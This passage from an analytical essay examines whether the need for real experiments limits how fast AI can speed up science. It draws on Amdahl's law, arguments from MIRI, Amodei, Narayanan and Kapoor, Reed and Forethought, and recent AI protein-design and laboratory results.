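Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result by known methods. They think that building theories and choosing the right questions are separate skills, and note that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The distinction seems right, but turn-the-crank problems can still be very hard. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes a calculation he had set as a challenge to AI companies because physicists knew how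 to do it in principle but it looked out of reach in practice. Claude did it within about a month. The calculation predicts how particles would scatter in a simplified theory that doesn't describe our world, so even a flawless calculation may not describe how real particles behave.

In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws and the irregular orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. His reasoning was about equally good both times, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to find out that only Neptune existed.

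An AI might in principle be able to work out the drug's missing reaction from known laws. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. If an AI could solve them for paracetamol and the liver's enzymes, it could discover the poisonous by-product without a laboratory and add it to the simulated liver.

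The difficulty is serious, though, because an exact description of n particles that can each be in two states may need 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A drug and an enzyme together contain thousands of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work well for some molecules and badly for others, and they find out which by comparing the results with measurements. An AI can calculate that a new kind of molecule is safe, but it may need a few real measurements before anyone can tell how far to trust the calculation.

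## Do experiments set the pace for an AI that thinks fast?

Waiting for even a few real measurements could take up most of an AI's time. Suppose the sealed AI plans each test in a minute and the liver cells then take a week to respond. Thinking ten times faster would save 54 seconds a week. People disagree about how many such weeks a clever enough AI would need.

### The hour in the shop

MIRI's If Anyone Builds It uses a shopping trip to illustrate the problem. The trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to an hour and 12 minutes, so the trip is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle can make the trip more than three times faster.

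If a share w of the time is fixed and the rest goes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. The speed-up stays below 1 ÷ w, however large s gets.

Suppose a human team needs ten days for each round of tests on the new drug, eight to plan and interpret the tests and two for the cells to respond. An AI that works 1,000 times faster does the team's eight days of work in about 12 minutes, but each round still takes two days. A project of 20 rounds shrinks from 200 days to 40. Thinking even faster would save almost no more time, but thinking better could still save a lot. If the AI learned enough from each result to finish in five rounds, the project would take ten days.

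The AI can also shorten the wait by running more tests at once. The factory machine, for example, stalls above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees. If each test takes a week and the AI halves the range each time, it can find the threshold to within a degree in seven tests. These take seven weeks, because it needs each result to choose the next test. With nine identical machines, it can test every ten degrees from 10 to 90 in the first week, then nine temperatures inside the right ten-degree stretch in the second. That takes 18 tests but only two weeks. With 99 machines it could finish in one week, and more thinking or more machines would not shorten that unless the AI found a faster test.

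### MIRI's ways to save on experiments

MIRI expects experiments to slow an AI down much less than the shopping trip suggests, because a good thinker would keep looking for ways around them. The evidence supports some of MIRI's suggestions much better than others.

Running tests in parallel has the best record. The Human Genome Project suited this approach because laboratories could read different stretches of DNA at the same time without waiting for each other's results. The project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but better methods and equipment let it finish two years early and $300 million under budget. A draft covering about 90% of the genome was ready in June 2000, nearly three years before the end, contrary to MIRI's claim that most of the mapping happened in the last two years.

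MIRI also suggests combining many tests in one experiment and accepting data that are harder to interpret. Eberhardt and colleagues' theorem supports this, since it shows that 11 experiments can replace 1,023 if a researcher can control enough variables at once.

Another suggestion is to replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 15 such tests is right 95% of the time, provided their errors are independent, which they often aren't. For example, HepG2, a widely used line of cultured liver cells, has very little of the enzymes that turn paracetamol into its poisonous by-product. Tests on those cells would all miss the same danger, however many were run.

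Sometimes an engineer can skip a test by building something that works whichever theory is right. MIRI gives the example of GPS satellites, which it says had one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The test satellite of 1977 actually carried an atomic clock with a correction that engineers could switch on. They left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock gained about 38 microseconds a day, within 1% of Einstein's prediction, and then switched it on. The switch let them launch before everyone agreed about relativity, but they still ran the test. A switch also covers only one yes-or-no question, and ten independent questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Some products can't be corrected this way at all, such as a drug that a patient has already swallowed.

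MIRI points out that people already think more before a trial when a failure would waste more time or money. Programmers try things constantly because a failed program run wastes little of either, while the builders of space probes plan for years. But those builders also shake their probes and freeze them in vacuum chambers before launch, so they replace trials in space partly with trials on the ground.

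The most speculative suggestion is to build new devices that run the experiments, such as a bacterium that makes every drug the AI tests, or one that receives instructions by radio. MIRI doesn't cite a working version of either, and developing one would presumably take many experiments.

Its remaining suggestion is to think harder about old data. Einstein's use of other people's measurements and robots that learn to walk in simulation both support this, but both depended on earlier measurements that happened to contain the answer.

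### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thinks we should ask how much extra intelligence helps when other resources are scarce, as economists do with labor. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots.

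He lists five things that could limit what extra intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are chaotic, which makes them hard to predict far ahead. If errors in a forecast grow tenfold every week, a starting measurement that is 1,000 times more precise extends the forecast by only three weeks. Laws, customs and the duty not to harm people rule out some experiments. Finally, no amount of intelligence can get around the laws of physics.

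Amodei thinks intelligence can loosen most of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than a tenth of the time progress takes now, and a hundredfold speed-up only if it makes up no more than a hundredth. Amodei doubts that anyone could do a century of biology in one year, because too many experiments would have to go right the first time.

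Amodei doesn't measure how much of the waiting is unavoidable. He argues that the share is small because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and most of them don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once. The same few people also tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Some readers found him too cautious, since AIs might become far smarter than he assumes and direct robots that run laboratories much faster than people do. Robots would save technicians time, but they wouldn't speed up the cells themselves.

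COVID-19 vaccines show both how much thought can speed up development and where it stops helping. Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Volunteers received the first doses in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A perfect designer could have saved at most two days. Amodei says approval arguably should have taken about two months, but that would have required changing the trials and the rules, not the design.

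He argues more convincingly that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. A trial needs about 385 patients in each group to tell a 60% recovery rate from a 50% one, by the same formula that gave 385 tries of each repair. If the drug raised the recovery rate to 90%, about 17 patients in each group would be enough. An AI that designs a much better drug therefore needs far fewer patients to show that the drug works. But checking the drug's safety takes just as many patients however well it works. A trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

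### When the experiment is on people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect experiments to slow AI down much more than Amodei does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve in a loop, where a better program collects better data, which then improve the program. The loop took hours for AlphaZero but more than twenty years for the cars, because developers could put more cars on harder roads only after the previous step had proved safe enough.

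American drivers have roughly one fatal crash every 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need them to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. At 100,000 miles a year per car, that would take one car 3,000 years or 3,000 cars one year. But the fleet would expose the public to just as many miles with an unproven driver. MIRI's list omits the fact that running trials in parallel reduces the wait without reducing the harm.

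Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations depend on tacit knowledge, so AI developers will have to repeat the loop in each industry, and perhaps in each company. Privacy rules may prevent developers from pooling what they learn. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy will often require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI companies scale these up quickly. An AI could think of many more tax reforms than it could test.

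One of their examples is a program from Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, that was meant to warn doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so its successes on past records included cases that a doctor had already noticed. This is a good warning about learning from records, but a careful reader could have found the mistake by looking at the list of inputs, so more thought might have replaced a trial in real hospitals.

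Their argument about permission is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. It is strongest for drugs and public policy. It is much weaker for a factory that can spare a few machines for tests, where a failed trial costs money but hurts nobody.

### Reed on data that nobody has yet

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that for most tasks the data an AI needs don't exist until somebody puts the AI to work. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now. People have written plenty about negotiation, for example, but most of it is advice and commentary rather than step-by-step records. Learning from this, he says, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even a thousandfold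 gain in sample efficiency wouldn't help if there were no relevant data.

Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. An AI that practises in a data centre has to judge its own progress with tests, and tests can mislead. He notes that the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the answers that an automatic grader accepted on one well-known programming test. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He also argues that some facts don't exist before the AI acts. For example, what buyers will pay depends on choices they haven't made yet, so a simulator can't look it up.

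Reed is right that nobody can look up how buyers in the month-old market will respond to a price rise that no seller has tried. But there is usually some relevant data. Buyers in older markets have responded to thousands of price rises, and a prior learned from those can reduce the number of trials needed, as the records of old stalls did for the new factory machine. Reed's wider claim, that AI gets good only at what it has practised, looks weaker than it did in May, before GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people in games it had never seen. But those games run on a computer, where he would expect progress.

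### Forethought's reply

The research organisation Forethought gives the most detailed answer to arguments like Reed's. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), it considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research inside a data centre and kept improving their own software. Forethought accepts that today's language models need far more data than people do, but expects the AI systems doing the research to fix this by inventing a better learning algorithm.

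Forethought's argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. Forethought therefore argues that a method that learns quickly on digital tasks will probably learn quickly on others too.

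Such a learner would still need data about each job, but far less of it. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, it would have

1,000 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 333 years

of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year. It acknowledges that companies may refuse to share their data, but thinks AI developers could pay them well or promise to use each company's data only for that company.

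Recordings like these are passive data and have the usual gaps. They can miss emergencies, which experienced workers are often employed to handle. If an emergency comes up on average once in every 1,000 years of work, there is a 72% chance that 333 years of recordings don't include it.

Reed anticipated the idea of a better learner and objected that nobody can tell which learning algorithm is best without a varied set of real problems to try it on. He thinks evolution succeeded because it had such a set. Forethought answers that AI companies can develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real ones, and keep only what transfers. A method developed on mathematics that also works on accounting software, a fantasy game and a government's old computer system has already transferred to some very different tasks.

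Both have a point. Suppose developers pick ten real jobs at random and their system learns all ten. A system that could learn only 74% of jobs would do this about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so the developers could be fairly confident that theirs can learn more than 74%. If it learned 59 out of 59, they could be equally confident that it can learn more than 95%. So Reed is right that developers need real problems, but they need dozens to judge a learner, not millions. Testing a system on dozens of jobs could still take a long time, since one that manages a farm can't show whether it has learned the job before the harvest. Digital tasks would also be a poor substitute for the savanna if they lacked its noisy evidence, delayed results and fatal mistakes.

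Forethought expects other delays too. When AI systems invent a new technique, for instance, the next model won't have a million tutorials to learn it from. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the time the whole process takes. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that AI will probably need new methods to learn as efficiently as Forethought expects. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, thinks AI will reach that efficiency quickly, because human learning shows that it is possible.

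Forethought's argument is about jobs that people already know how to do, so there is somebody to record. But no one knows what a newly made drug does to the liver, and recording a thousand toxicologists at work wouldn't change that.

### How many proteins an AI has to test

Protein design is one of the few fields where we can roughly estimate how many experiments thinking can save. Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein in the body, and a protein designed to do this is called a binder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's models could design binders using reasoning and ordinary computer code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a partner laboratory tested 322 of GPT-6.2's small binder designs against five target proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound.

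If each design has a chance p of binding, independently of the others, the number of tests that gives a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 10.9% of designed candidates bind, about 26 tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. *Latent-X* (2025), a paper by the Latent Labs team, contrasts AI design with traditional drug discovery, which screens millions of candidates with low success. If one random candidate in a million would bind, reaching the same chance would take about three million tests. On those figures, designing candidates before testing them removes more than 99.99% of the laboratory work. The 26 tests can also run side by side, so the AI waits for only one batch.

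The average hides large differences between targets. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 18 of the 35 successes were against a single target and only one was against the hardest. GPT-6.2 also did only part of the design work in this experiment. It proposed the shapes, and specialised programs worked out the sequences of amino acids (the units that make up a protein) and chose which designs to send to the laboratory. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program from 2023, had a success rate of 19% in its original tests. OpenAI replies that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and what they count as binding, so the two rates don't show which system is better.

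In Anthropic's results from August 2026, Claude models ran whole design projects using openly available protein software, with no human input into the design decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that 354 of their 1,320 designs bound. Against one target, a protein called RBX1, 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs succeeded, compared with 3.7% of human entrants' designs in an earlier competition. By the same formula, the human entrants would need about 80 tests to be 95% sure of finding a binder, and Claude would need six. The entrants didn't all have the same tools or skill, so this is only a rough measure of how many tests better design saves.

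None of Claude's 90 designs definitely bound to another target, a smooth protein with little to grip. If 1% of such designs work, there is a 40% chance that all 90 would fail, so it would take many more tests to find out whether the method works there. The weaker of two Claude models also succeeded on a target where the stronger one failed, and Anthropic couldn't say why. Nobody yet seems able to predict whether a target will take six tests or hundreds without running them.

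These savings also depend on earlier laboratory work. The specialised programs learned from public collections of protein structures, including more than 200,000 that laboratories have worked out over about fifty years. Binding is also the quickest property to test. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on whether its proteins are toxic or strong enough to be useful. Answering those questions requires tests in cells, then animals, then people, and each stage takes longer than the last. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, even though they passed the laboratory tests.

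### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 hours of work in total. It said they had found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to CNN, nobody knew as of early October what the new system does.

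Biologists first noticed the repeated stretches of DNA now called CRISPR in 1987. In 2005 three research groups compared the DNA between the repeats with databases, found that some of it matched viruses, and guessed that CRISPR protects bacteria from infection. Two years later, scientists at the food company Danisco confirmed this by exposing yoghurt bacteria to viruses. Amodei cites the 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR and its use in gene editing as evidence that cleverer researchers could have moved much faster. They could surely have saved some of those years, but in 1987 the databases probably held too little viral DNA for anyone to find the match. Claude's agents had far larger databases to search. A guess about what their enzyme does might also come from the data, but somebody would still have to test it on living bacteria.

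### Laboratories that run all night

If an AI can't avoid experiments, its operators can make each one quicker to run. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) observed that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress depends on laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) makes the same point and describes an attempt to speed up that work. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and had the model look for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. These reactions finish in hours because no cells have to grow, so the project also used MIRI's idea of finding a faster test.

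Machine Herald's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks Build an Autonomous Lab* (2026) reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 reactions in six months, or about 200 a day, and reduced the cost of a gram of protein from $698 to $422. At one reaction a day, the same work would have taken almost a century. People still had to step in at times, and the result is for only one protein, so the best recipe for another could differ.

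GPT-5 mostly ran a very large number of experiments here, rather than replacing them with thought. That may have been sensible. If a recipe has ten ingredients and each can be at one of four strengths, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible mixtures, and it is hard to calculate how the ingredients affect each other. Testing 36,000 mixtures would cover about 3% of them. When a robot can run a reaction for very little money, trying a mixture may cost less than working out whether it is worth trying. GPT-5 is well behind today's best models, which might need fewer reactions to achieve the same result.

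In a laboratory without such a robot, an AI that only comes up with more ideas will mostly add to the queue of untested ones. It can help more by choosing which ideas to test. Suppose a laboratory can run eight tests a week and 5% of its ideas are right. It will confirm an average of 0.4 ideas a week, and doubling the number of ideas won't change that. If the AI can pick out ideas that are right 20% of the time, the laboratory will confirm an average of 1.6 a week with the same number of tests.
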